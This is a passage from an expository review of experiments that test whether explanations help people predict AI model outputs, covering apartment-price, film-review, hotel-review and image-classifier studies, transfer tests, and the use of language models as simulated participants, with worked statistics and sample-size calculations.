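A person can simulate the model exactly on apartment 12 without questioning its prediction, just by applying the formula, which multiplies the three bathrooms by $350,000. To catch the error, they have to compare the prediction with what such an apartment would really sell for. The formula doesn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so people have to use their own knowledge of apartments to doubt that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom.

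Researchers who study decision-making call a related situation the broken leg problem. A model may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. People with the two-feature model had this kind of information, because they could see the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use.

People who could not see the model's coefficients may have corrected its prediction for apartment 12 better partly because they were wrong about the model. They apparently assumed it would account for the strange layout and guessed that it would predict a lower price. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. Those who simulated the model well had a higher guess on the screen. If simulation accuracy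 were equivalent to understanding, this would mean that people who could not see the coefficients corrected the model better partly because they understood it less.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suspected information overload, meaning that people miss the odd layout because the screen shows too much else. Their last two experiments are relevant to both explanations.

The third experiment, which recruited 1,000 people, asked for estimates of all twelve prices before introducing any model. Participants then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated the weight of advice,

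|u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1.0 million has gone half the way, for a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, which is not a significant difference. Relabelling the hidden model as a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

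This time, showing the coefficients did not detectably harm people's estimates for either odd apartment. This fits both explanations, because people had already considered each layout with no formula on the screen, and the number they saw while revising was their own price estimate rather than their guess at the model's prediction.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without guessing its predictions first, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a message with each odd apartment pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These were the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model still priced at $1.5 million:

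| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Message about the layout | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Visible coefficients again caused harm, but only without the message. A second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in just 350 square feet, gave a similar result. With the message, the remaining gap between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

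Anchoring on a guess at the model's prediction cannot fully explain the harm, because the harm returned when people had made no such guess. Overload fits the results better, but I would not treat it as established, since two coefficients are not much to take in. Overload should also have been worst for people who saw eight, yet in the first experiment the number of features made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price for apartment 12 (p = 0.29). Alternatively, a visible formula may make a high price look justified, an effect that a message about the layout would also counteract. The researchers did not record how participants reasoned, so the experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

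Whatever the mechanism, the message helped people correct the model's error by giving them information about the apartment, and it contained none about the model.

Knowing the rule can still help someone find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed apartment 12 by reading the formula and noticing that it would put an unreasonable price on extra bathrooms. They were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants only had to predict its output and estimate a price. A high simulation score is good evidence that people can predict what a model will do on similar items, but the claim that they will also notice its mistakes needs a separate test, with items on which the model is badly wrong.

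### How far the results reach

The participants were lay people who spent one short session on one task with linear models. Estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms immediately, and data scientists might have handled eight coefficients better. The findings about correcting errors also depend on only three apartments, one real and two invented.

Matching outputs worked in this experiment because two features predicted prices about as well as eight, and rounding hid the remaining differences. For images and text, complex models usually do better than simple ones, so their predictions differ. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left out such complex models because they could not have told whether people were responding to the presentation, the quality of the predictions or the number of features. For a complex model with no simple equivalent, researchers need another design, such as Hase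 and Bansal's before-and-after test.

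## 2020: testing the same people before and after an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal tested the same people on one neural network before and after an explanation, so they did not need a simple model that matched a complicated one.

One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right on 80.93 per cent of unseen sentences. Another used census records (tabular data) to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83.49 per cent of the time. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involved probabilities.

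### The two tests

The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 inputs, with the true answer and the network's output for each but no explanations. They then predicted the network's outputs on 32 new inputs (or 16 if they were short of time) without looking back at the examples. Next, they returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations. Finally, they predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

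The counterfactual test had two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its true answer, the network's output on it, and an altered version. They then predicted the network's output on the altered version. The second round added only an explanation of the output on the original input. A program altered the inputs by swapping a few words of a review for related ones, or by changing one to three entries in a census record.

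In either test, the two rounds of predictions correspond to the 60 and the 63 in the left-hand column of the invented lending table.

### What each control removes

Even when the model stays the same, scores can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding it, such as leakage of the answer. LIME, one of the methods in the study, includes a predicted output in its explanation, so anyone who saw the explanation for a test item could copy the answer. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained different inputs from the ones they tested participants on. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for both. In the counterfactual test, the explanations were of the original inputs, whose outputs participants could already see.

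People also learn from examples alone. Someone who notices that the network classified several sarcastic reviews as positive may expect it to do so again. Comparing people who had seen 16 explained examples with people who had seen nothing would therefore mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of the examples. Participants in this study saw the unexplained examples first, so the baseline already included what they learned from the examples alone.

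Knowledge of the subject can also produce a false gain. Someone who judged every review correctly would predict about 81 per cent of the review network's outputs, so an explanation that only helped people read the reviews more carefully could raise their scores. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose items on which the network was right half the time, with positive and negative outputs equally common. Always giving the true answer, or always answering "positive", then scores 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, each altered input had an even chance of getting the same output as the original, so always predicting "no change" would also score about 50 per cent.

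This balance makes the test items unlike the inputs people would normally see. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy in predicting the network's output from 50 to 70 per cent on reviews the network gets wrong, but lowers it from 80 to 75 per cent on reviews it gets right. Their score on balanced items rises from 65 to 72.5 per cent, but on ordinary reviews, 81 per cent of which the network gets right, it stays at about 74 per cent. These people have learned something about the network's errors, but they would not predict its output any better in everyday use.

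Participants also had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a narrow explanation might look better than it is. For example, someone using a rule that applies to only 8 of 32 items could answer those 8 correctly, skip the other 24, and get a perfect score. If they had to guess on the other 24 and got half of them right, they would score 20 out of 32, or 62.5 per cent.

Finally, everyone who worked with the same dataset got the same items, in both rounds. Otherwise, a score might rise because the second set of questions was easier. But the results then depend on a small set of items, and each additional participant adds less information than one answering new items would.

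Later researchers have not always kept these controls. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a test in which participants first classified texts themselves, then saw explanations of the same texts and predicted the model's outputs. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, which could reveal the model's output. The models were right on 80 to 90 per cent of the items, so participants could also score well just by classifying the texts correctly.

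### Two clear gains among five methods

Of the 32 students who took part, Hase and Bansal excluded two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten people took a second test with a new dataset and a new method, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table shows how much scores changed after the explanations, in percentage points. The review and census columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both datasets.

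| Method | What people saw | Reviews | Census | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with weights, from a simple formula that imitates the model near this input | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the model very probably gives the same output | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | A similar known case, with the features that matter most to the similarity | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
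| Decision Boundary | A series of small edits that ends by changing the output | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| Average score before explanations | – | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. LIME raised scores on the census data by 11.25 points (p = .014, margin of error 8.83 points), from 70.74 to 81.99 per cent according to the slides for *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Prototype raised scores in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = .032, margin of error 8.55 points).

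These are weak results for a table with 20 comparisons. Even if no explanation had any effect, on average one of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. A standard correction for the ten comparisons by dataset, or for the ten by kind of test, would require a p-value below .005, and neither gain has one.

Memory may have limited how well people did in the forward test. Some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when making their predictions. Prototype explanations seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where people could look at them while answering.

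Some explanations also left out what people needed. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. Anchor's rule for the original output applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave people no help with the altered version. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after the explanations, and accuracy didn't improve with any method. No reviewer would write the altered sentence, which is a common problem with the computer-generated reviews.

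Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets, although Composite produced no clear gain. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest link remains possible.

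*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), another before-and-after study, found a sharper conflict between people's ratings and their performance. Participants predicted the output of programs that try to recognise machine-written text. They did 13.12 per cent worse after seeing LIME explanations (p = 0.006), yet they rated LIME the most useful of the three methods. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also warns that people's perceived and actual understanding often differ.

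### Whose outputs did Prototype users predict?

LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary can explain any model from the outside. Prototype replaces the network's last layer with one that compares each input with stored cases, 40 per class for reviews and 20 per class for census records. The score for a class is

the largest value of e^(−d²) among the stored cases of that class,

where d is the distance between the input and a stored case in the network's internal representation. The class with the closest stored case therefore wins. This is a new model, with its own task accuracy: 80.64 per cent on reviews, against 80.93 for the original, and 81.90 per cent on census records, against 83.49.

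Hase and Bansal do not say explicitly, even in the appendix, which model's outputs the Prototype users predicted. It was probably the prototype model, since Hase and Bansal describe the method as a neural model that also produces explanations, and the code notes for *Evaluating Explainable AI* mention collecting test data with both kinds of model. For Composite, by contrast, they kept the network's earlier layers fixed because they wanted to explain the original network.

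Some details fit the other reading, that everyone predicted the original network. Everyone who worked with the same dataset saw the same inputs, and the paper's examples give a single output for both LIME and Prototype users. But that could also happen if the two models agreed on those items.

If people predicted the prototype model, the 9.53-point gain still cannot come from a switch to a simpler model, because they faced the same model before and after the explanation. But comparing this gain with LIME's would be unfair. As in the lending example, the same learning can raise scores more on one model than on another, so Prototype might show a larger gain than LIME even if people learn no more from its explanations. The tables give only an average score across all methods before explanations, so they don't show whether the prototype model was easier to predict from the start.

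If people predicted the original network instead, the comparison between methods is fairer, but the Prototype explanations described a different model from the one people were predicting. By the earlier formula for disagreement, two review models with these accuracies could give different outputs on 0.29 to 38.43 per cent of inputs. A figure near the top of that range is unlikely because the prototype model started from the original's trained layers.

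### How many answers a small gain requires

Most entries in the results table rest on about 200 responses, which is too few to detect a small gain. If n answers in each round are independent and a share p of them is correct, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between rounds is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With p = 0.65 and n = 200, this is about 0.093, or 9 percentage points. To bring the margin down to 3 points, n must be

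2 × 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,940.

Cutting the margin of error to a third takes roughly nine times as many answers. At 32 items per person, that means about 61 people for each method on one dataset and one kind of test, compared with about four in Hase and Bansal's study.

But the answers in their study were not independent. The same people answered the same items twice, which usually makes a change easier to detect, because people who find an item hard the first time tend to find it hard again. However, each person supplied many answers, and 200 answers from four people are weaker evidence about people in general than 200 answers from 200 people. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by repeatedly resampling both the participants and the items. Their margins ranged from 7.91 to 13.25 points, not far from the result of the simple calculation.

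An explanation method that showed no clear gain may still have helped. The change for Anchor on reviews was 1.71 points with a margin of 9.43, which is compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 8 points to a gain of about 11.

### A second try at the same questions

Improvement in the second round could have causes other than the explanations, though Hase and Bansal wrote that it could not. In the forward test, people saw the 16 examples explained, but they also studied them a second time. In both tests, they had a second chance to think about the same items, and their scores could rise with practice or fall with tiredness.

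Averaged over the five methods, scores rose by only 0.2 points in the forward test but by 6.1 in the counterfactual test, where every method showed a gain. Either practice or five mildly helpful explanations would produce a general rise like this. The data cannot show which did, because no group repeated the test without seeing any explanations.

Comparing methods partly separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of practice, because practice should benefit all groups about equally. Compared with the average gain of the other four methods, Prototype's counterfactual gain was 4.3 points higher and LIME's gain on census records was 8.2 points higher. If practice accounts for most of the gain shared by all groups, Prototype's own contribution could be less than half of the reported 9.53 points.

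Chance can also create a gain, because a group that was unlucky in the first round will tend to do better in the second. This effect is called regression to the mean. Hase and Bansal checked for it and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the average, or in one case no more than 1.15 points below it, so an unlucky start does not explain those gains.

A parallel control group would deal with practice directly. Its members would go through the same rounds without ever seeing an explanation, and the effect of the explanation would be

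(after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, without explanations).

If the group that saw the explanation rose from 63 to 73 and the group that didn't rose from 63 to 69, the explanation would have added 4 points rather than 10. This estimate is better but noisier, because it combines the random error of two changes. If the answers were independent, a margin of error of 3 points would require about 3,900 answers per round in each group.

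### Later tests with parallel groups

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 lay people on a model that predicts income. One group read explanations in a written report, and the other chose questions and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups predicted the model's outputs for the same cases at the start and at the end. The chat group understood the model better at the end (p < 0.004). Practice that both groups shared cannot explain this difference, but the study compared two ways of receiving explanations, so the difference does not show whether explanations help at all. Participants also made their first predictions before seeing any of the model's outputs, so the gain within each group includes what they learned from those outputs alone.

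Mindlin and colleagues also tried to reduce the memory problem. Right after each explained example, and before the final test, participants predicted the output on a modified version of that example.

Another option is to give every group explanations but vary their quality. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), four groups learned to predict how an AI classifies graphs of values over time. A heatmap marked the part of each graph that supposedly mattered, and it overlapped with the right part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. All four groups had the same kind of practice and the same explanation format, so a difference in their scores would suggest that the content of the explanations mattered.

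Experience with machine learning has not made explanations clearly more useful. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with such experience. The participants looked at photographs and predicted whether blurring part of the image would change the output of a model that detects buses and trains. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other six saw one of three kinds of heatmap, either with the training examples only or with the test images as well.

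People without explanations were right 56.9 per cent of the time. The other groups scored between 54.2 and 68.1 per cent, and none differed significantly from the group without explanations. Even heatmaps that the researchers designed to be simple and informative gave no clear benefit. When the model detected a bus or train, these heatmaps highlighted a vehicle if there was one, and when it detected neither, they showed a random scatter.

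The study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Each group had about six people, who answered 12 questions each, and the margin of error for a group's score was around 11 points. That is about the margin 72 independent answers would give, so it probably understates the uncertainty from having so few people.

The participants' written comments suggest that studying the heatmaps may have led people to miss a simple rule they could have learned from the model's outputs. When the model had not detected a bus or train, blurring the image did not change its output. Among people without explanations, 83.3 per cent described this pattern, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with ordinary heatmaps and 33.3 per cent of those with the specially designed ones. One person who had seen ordinary heatmaps thought the main problem was vehicles photographed at too sharp an angle. The groups were small,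 so the percentages are rough.

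## 2020–2022: testing people on the original model after the help is removed

Hase and Bansal could compare people before and after an explanation because the network stayed the same. Suppose instead that the bank has already replaced its lending program with a modified one and gave its clerks an explanation on the same day. A before-and-after study of the modified program would show that clerks gain 7 points from learning, from 78 to 85. It could not show how well they now predict the original program, which made every decision before the change and may still be running at other branches.

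A transfer test directly measures whether people understand the original model better. People learn with the help of an explanation or a simplified model, the researchers take that help away, and everyone then predicts the original model's outputs. In the invented lending table, clerks score 63 on this test, compared with 60 before they have learned anything. Both scores are for predicting the original program, so the difference can't come from the modified program being easier to predict.

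### Taking the heatmaps away

Hase and Bansal's forward test already hid the explanations before people made their predictions. Colin and colleagues did the same with image classifiers. Participants, in groups of about 30, studied images together with the classifier's outputs. Most groups also saw one kind of heatmap marking the parts that mattered to the classifier. One group instead saw heatmaps that contained no information about the classifier, in case any extra marking made people look harder. All participants then predicted the classifier's outputs on new images without heatmaps.

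These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last of three sessions, with two of the six heatmap methods:

| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| GradCAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Anyone who noticed this in a few heatmaps could use it for the rest of the test, and people who had learned with GradCAM did 21 points better than people who had learned without heatmaps. On the ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none of the six methods did better than no heatmap over the three sessions. So people can retain what they learn from an explanation, at least when the model relies on something easy to remember,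 such as snow in the background.

### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people much more contact with the model. The study used two classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One, a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word, was right 87.8 per cent of the time. The other, built on the neural language model BERT, was right 89.8 per cent of the time. People are right only about 60 per cent of the time on this task, so they could not predict the models' labels well just by judging the reviews themselves.

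The 173 participants were split into seven groups of about 25. Each person spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that there was less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its answer, without altering the hotel experience it described. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. In the groups with explanations, highlights marked the influential words, but only in the training reviews. People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's output on about 225 different texts.

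Two of the BERT groups saw highlights from a surrogate, a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of those reviews. One of the two groups also saw the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each class.

| Model | Help during training | Outputs predicted correctly (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Drop in confidence at test (points) |
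|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its word weights | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Surrogate's word weights | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| BERT | Surrogate's word weights and word list | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

No explanation reliably raised simulation accuracy. The best group was an estimated 3.4 points above the BERT group without help, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.0 to 8.8. The scores are also about what people would get by ignoring the model. Someone who judges 60 per cent of reviews correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, will agree with BERT on

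0.6 × 0.898 + 0.4 × 0.102 ≈ 58 per cent

of them. The result for logistic regression is the more surprising one, since researchers usually count such models as interpretable. But its rule is a sum over every word in the review, which nobody can do in their head.

The analysis could hide some learning because Arora and colleagues calculated simulation accuracy over all 30 reviews, including the first ones. They did this because people always guessed before they saw any highlights. If accuracy had climbed steadily from 50 to 60 per cent, the table would show 55 per cent.

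The editing results show why the help must be removed before the test. With the logistic regression's word weights on the screen, people flipped 36.7 per cent of the training reviews, against 8.2 per cent in the group without them. On the test reviews, where neither group saw the weights, they flipped 16.0 and 15.0 per cent. A study that left the weights visible during the test would have reported a more than fourfold gain. At test, people who had trained with the weights lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the other group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the interval they report runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is weak.

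The word list worked much better. People who had seen it flipped an estimated 18.7 percentage points more of the test reviews than the BERT group without help (interval 10.8 to 26.6). After the list was removed, they still used its words in about one in five edits. What they learned from the surrogate, a simple imitation of BERT, transferred to manipulating BERT itself.

Yet the same people predicted BERT's outputs no better than anyone else. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without knowing how the model combines everything in a review. Someone who knows that "family" pushes the model towards "fake" can delete the word and watch the confidence fall. To predict the output, they would have to weigh that word against all the others. The test reviews also still showed the model's confidence live, so participants could find out by trial and error which remembered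 words worked.

### When the student is another model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, had applied the same rule to machines a year earlier. A teacher model classified film reviews as positive or negative. A student model trained on the teacher's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the teacher's outputs on new reviews with no explanations at all. The value of an explanation method is

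A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them),

where A is the student's simulation accuracy.

Removing the explanations at test makes leakage useless. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues made up a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of the words if the output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. If these highlights were visible at test, a student could get every answer from them. When they were removed, a student trained with them on 1,000 reviews scored 82.8 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent for a student trained without explanations. Highlights based on attention, the weights with which the teacher combines the words, raised the score to 93.9 per cent.

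Explanations helped most when examples were scarce. In a question-answering task, they raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but made no difference with 16,000. The explanations helped the student learn this task from fewer examples, but it would have learned the same things from enough examples alone.

Using no explanation as the baseline can still overstate a method's benefit. One of the weaker students, trained on 4,000 reviews, scored 71.1 per cent without explanations, 78.1 with attention highlights and 75.8 with randomly chosen words highlighted. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted.

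Pruthi and colleagues then tried the test on 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the teacher's outputs on 20 without them. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the model was right on half of the reviews. People scored 68.0 per cent after LIME highlights, 69.0 after attention highlights and 75.0 after random words were highlighted. None of the differences was significant, and with ten people per group only a very large one could have been. There was no untrained group, so the scores don't show how much of the teacher's behaviour people had learned and how many of its mistakes they would have made anyway. The results from the machine students show that attention highlights contain usable information about the teacher, but this experiment gives no sign that people can learn it from 40 examples.

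### Surrogates that nobody checks against the original

The transfer test researchers most often skip is the one that checks whether people who understand a surrogate also understand the model it imitates. They fit a small decision tree to a complex model, find that people can follow the tree, and conclude that the complex model has become understandable.

Lage and colleagues built this step into their definition of a good neural network. Around each input, they generated 10,000 similar ones and recorded whether the network gave the same output. They then fitted deeper and deeper decision trees until one matched the network on 90 per cent of held-out inputs. Under their definition, the network's interpretability score depends on how quickly people can simulate these trees. They never timed anyone doing this, because their human experiments used ordinary decision trees and they scored the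 networks with computed measures such as path length.

A good score would show that people can read small trees. How far it carries over to the network depends on where the errors fall. If a person predicts the tree correctly on a share a of inputs, and the tree matches the network on a share f, then with yes-or-no outputs the person's accuracy on the network lies between

a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|.

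For a = 0.95 and f = 0.90, that is between 85 and 95 per cent. This range holds only while the user can see the tree, and only for inputs like those on which the researchers measured f. The next input has a different tree, so someone who has memorised the first one has no reason to expect it to apply.

Unfamiliar inputs are a particular risk. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares neural networks with simplified versions that keep only the main components of some internal representations. The two behaved alike on familiar data but less so on new kinds, such as programming languages absent from the training data. On the new data, the simplified versions often did worse than the originals, so someone who perfectly understood a simplified version would underestimate what the original can do.

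The problem remains unsolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that a surrogate may contain features that the original lacks. It also considers the case of researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a surrogate and must decide whether the original is therefore safe.

A user test is most informative on inputs where the surrogate and the original model disagree, because a person who gives the surrogate's answer on those inputs has learned the surrogate rather than the original.

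### Changing the model after people have learned it

Software updates reverse the direction of transfer, because people learn the original model and then have to work with its replacement. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with an assembly-line game. (This is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) An AI called Marvin classifies each object as defective or not, and the player either accepts its answer or has the object checked. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and checking earns nothing. The true answers are random, so players can't learn to do the task themselves. They can only learn when Marvin is wrong, for example on blue squares.

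Marvin was 80 per cent accurate at first, so a player who always accepted its answers would have earned nothing on average. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, the remaining errors still fit the old pattern. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for instance. For others, the update introduced new kinds of errors. Their knowledge of the old version now misled them, and they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved.

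Bansal and colleagues measured earnings instead of predictions of Marvin's output. Marvin's errors depended on two features before the update and three after it, which made the new pattern harder to learn. Because no group learned the updated Marvin from the start, it is unclear how much of the loss came from the harder pattern and how much from outdated expectations.

Ordinary retraining can change many of a model's decisions. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and calculated the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right. Across three real datasets and two kinds of model, this share ranged from 40 to 76 per cent, although every new version performed better overall.

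*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* describes training a network to be easier to explain by penalising it wherever a simple linear formula fails to match it locally. Accuracy generally held up. In the user study, each participant worked with the normal and modified networks side by side from the same starting point. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about house prices, and limited everyone to five rounds to minimise learning. This design suits a comparison of how useful the explanations are, but the explanations stayed on the screen throughout, and no participant learned on the modified network and then worked with the normal one without help.

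### A crossed design

None of the studies discussed here includes the full experiment needed to separate the causes. In the bank example, researchers would randomly assign clerks to learn on the original or the modified program for the same length of time. A third group would get no training, only the short look at sample outputs that everybody gets. All three groups would then predict both programs' decisions on the same applications, without explanations or feedback. They would know which program they were predicting, and half of each group would start with the original.

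Take the untrained clerks and those who learned on the modified program. An ordinary study reports that the score rose from 60 to 85. The other two cells show why:

| What produced the gain | Untrained, original | Trained, original | Untrained, modified | Trained, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding alone | 60 | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| Simplification alone | 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Both, as in the lending example | 60 | 63 | 78 | 85 |
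| Learning that fits only the modified program | 60 | 60 | 60 | 85 |

If the gain comes only from better understanding, training raises the score by 25 points on either program. If it comes only from simplification, even untrained clerks score 85 on the modified program. The lending example combines the two. In the last row, the modified program is no easier for untrained clerks, but they can learn it, and what they learn doesn't help them with the original.

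That last row is also the main objection to relying on a transfer test alone. Clerks may understand the modified program well and fail on the original simply because the two programs differ. Suppose the programs agree on 69 per cent of applications, and a clerk who predicts the modified one with 85 per cent accuracy makes the same predictions for the original. If the clerk's mistakes are spread evenly, the score on the original is

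0.69 × 0.85 + 0.31 × 0.15 ≈ 63 per cent.

So the clerk in the lending example could score 63 on the original program and still understand the modified one well. The score is still poor, and a bank would be wrong to claim that its clerks understood the original. Researchers can tell whether a clerk has learned the modified program or is guessing by separately scoring the applications on which the two programs disagree. On those applications, this clerk would be right about the original only 15 per cent of the time, while a guessing clerk would be right about half the time.

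Another objection is that people may learn something that the test misses because the original is too hard. The scores of the clerks who learned on the original help address this. If they score 80 on it, the program was learnable in the time available, and the lessons from the modified one did not carry over. If they also score 63, the original may be too hard to learn, or too laborious to work through during the test. Slack and colleagues concluded that people short of time cannot simulate neural networks, even the tiny ones in their experiment, so clerks with low scores may have lost patience. An easier second task would help. The editing task of Arora and colleagues detected knowledge that their prediction task missed.

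Then there is the number of answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each cell needs about

n = 7.84 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the cells compared) ÷ (effect)²

independent answers, where p is the share correct in a cell. The 18-point difference between the programs for untrained clerks compares two cells and needs about 100 answers in each. The 4-point interaction compares four and needs about 3,800 in each. The 3-point gain on the original, which is the result a transfer test is looking for, needs about 4,100.

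If each clerk answers for 32 applications per program, collecting 4,100 answers per group takes about 130 clerks in each of the three groups. The study would need more in practice, because answers from the same person are not independent. Arora and colleagues had about 25 people per group and spent roughly $4,000. They paid each participant $20 before bonuses, and at that rate 390 people would cost $7,800.

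## 2020–2026: language models in place of human participants

Simulation tests are far cheaper with language models than with people. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with 20 predictions each, roughly 490,000 answers in total, for about $7. A language model that receives each prompt separately also carries nothing over between rounds, so practice and tiredness can't affect the second.

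The drawback of using language models as participants is that they can often do the task themselves. A language model asked how another program will classify a film review can classify the review itself and give that answer. People can do this too, but on some tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, their own answers are not accurate enough to help much. Language models can be nearly as accurate as the models they are supposed to predict, so a high score may be weak evidence of what they learned from an explanation.

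### Separating leaked answers from other help

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid crediting an explanation when a simulator could predict the output from the input alone, or when the explanation gave the answer away. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" was one of the choices. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which gives the answer even to someone who hasn't seen the question.

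Their simulator was T5, a language model they trained on the outputs of the model it had to predict. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so the same simulator could make three predictions for each item: from both, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator predicts correctly from it alone.

Write c(x, e) = 1 if the simulator is right when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong. Define c(x) in the same way for the input alone. Then

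LAS₀ = average of c(x, e) − c(x) over the items with non-leaking explanations,

LAS₁ = average of c(x, e) − c(x) over the items with leaking explanations,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2.

Here is an invented test with 100 items:

| Explanations | Items | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation as well | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 |
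| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 |

Simulation accuracy rises from 72 to 91 per cent, a gain of 19 points, but LAS is only (25 − 5) ÷ 2 = 10. LAS weights the two groups equally so that leaking explanations don't dominate the score just because there are more of them.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On multiple-choice questions that require common sense, explanations written by people gave a simulation accuracy of 90.11 per cent and a LAS of 14.73. Explanations that a model wrote to fit its own answers gave a higher simulation accuracy, 92.31 per cent. But their LAS was −1.31, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so they had no detectable benefit after adjusting for leakage.

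Equal weighting can also make the score depend heavily on a few items. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues estimated that 97 per cent of human-written explanations leak. In a test of 1,000 such items, the 30 whose explanations don't leak would determine half of the score.

The no-explanation baseline, c(x), is the part of LAS that helps distinguish better understanding of a model from a simpler model. Because the simulator was trained on the model's outputs, this baseline includes both the simulator's general knowledge and what it learned from those examples.

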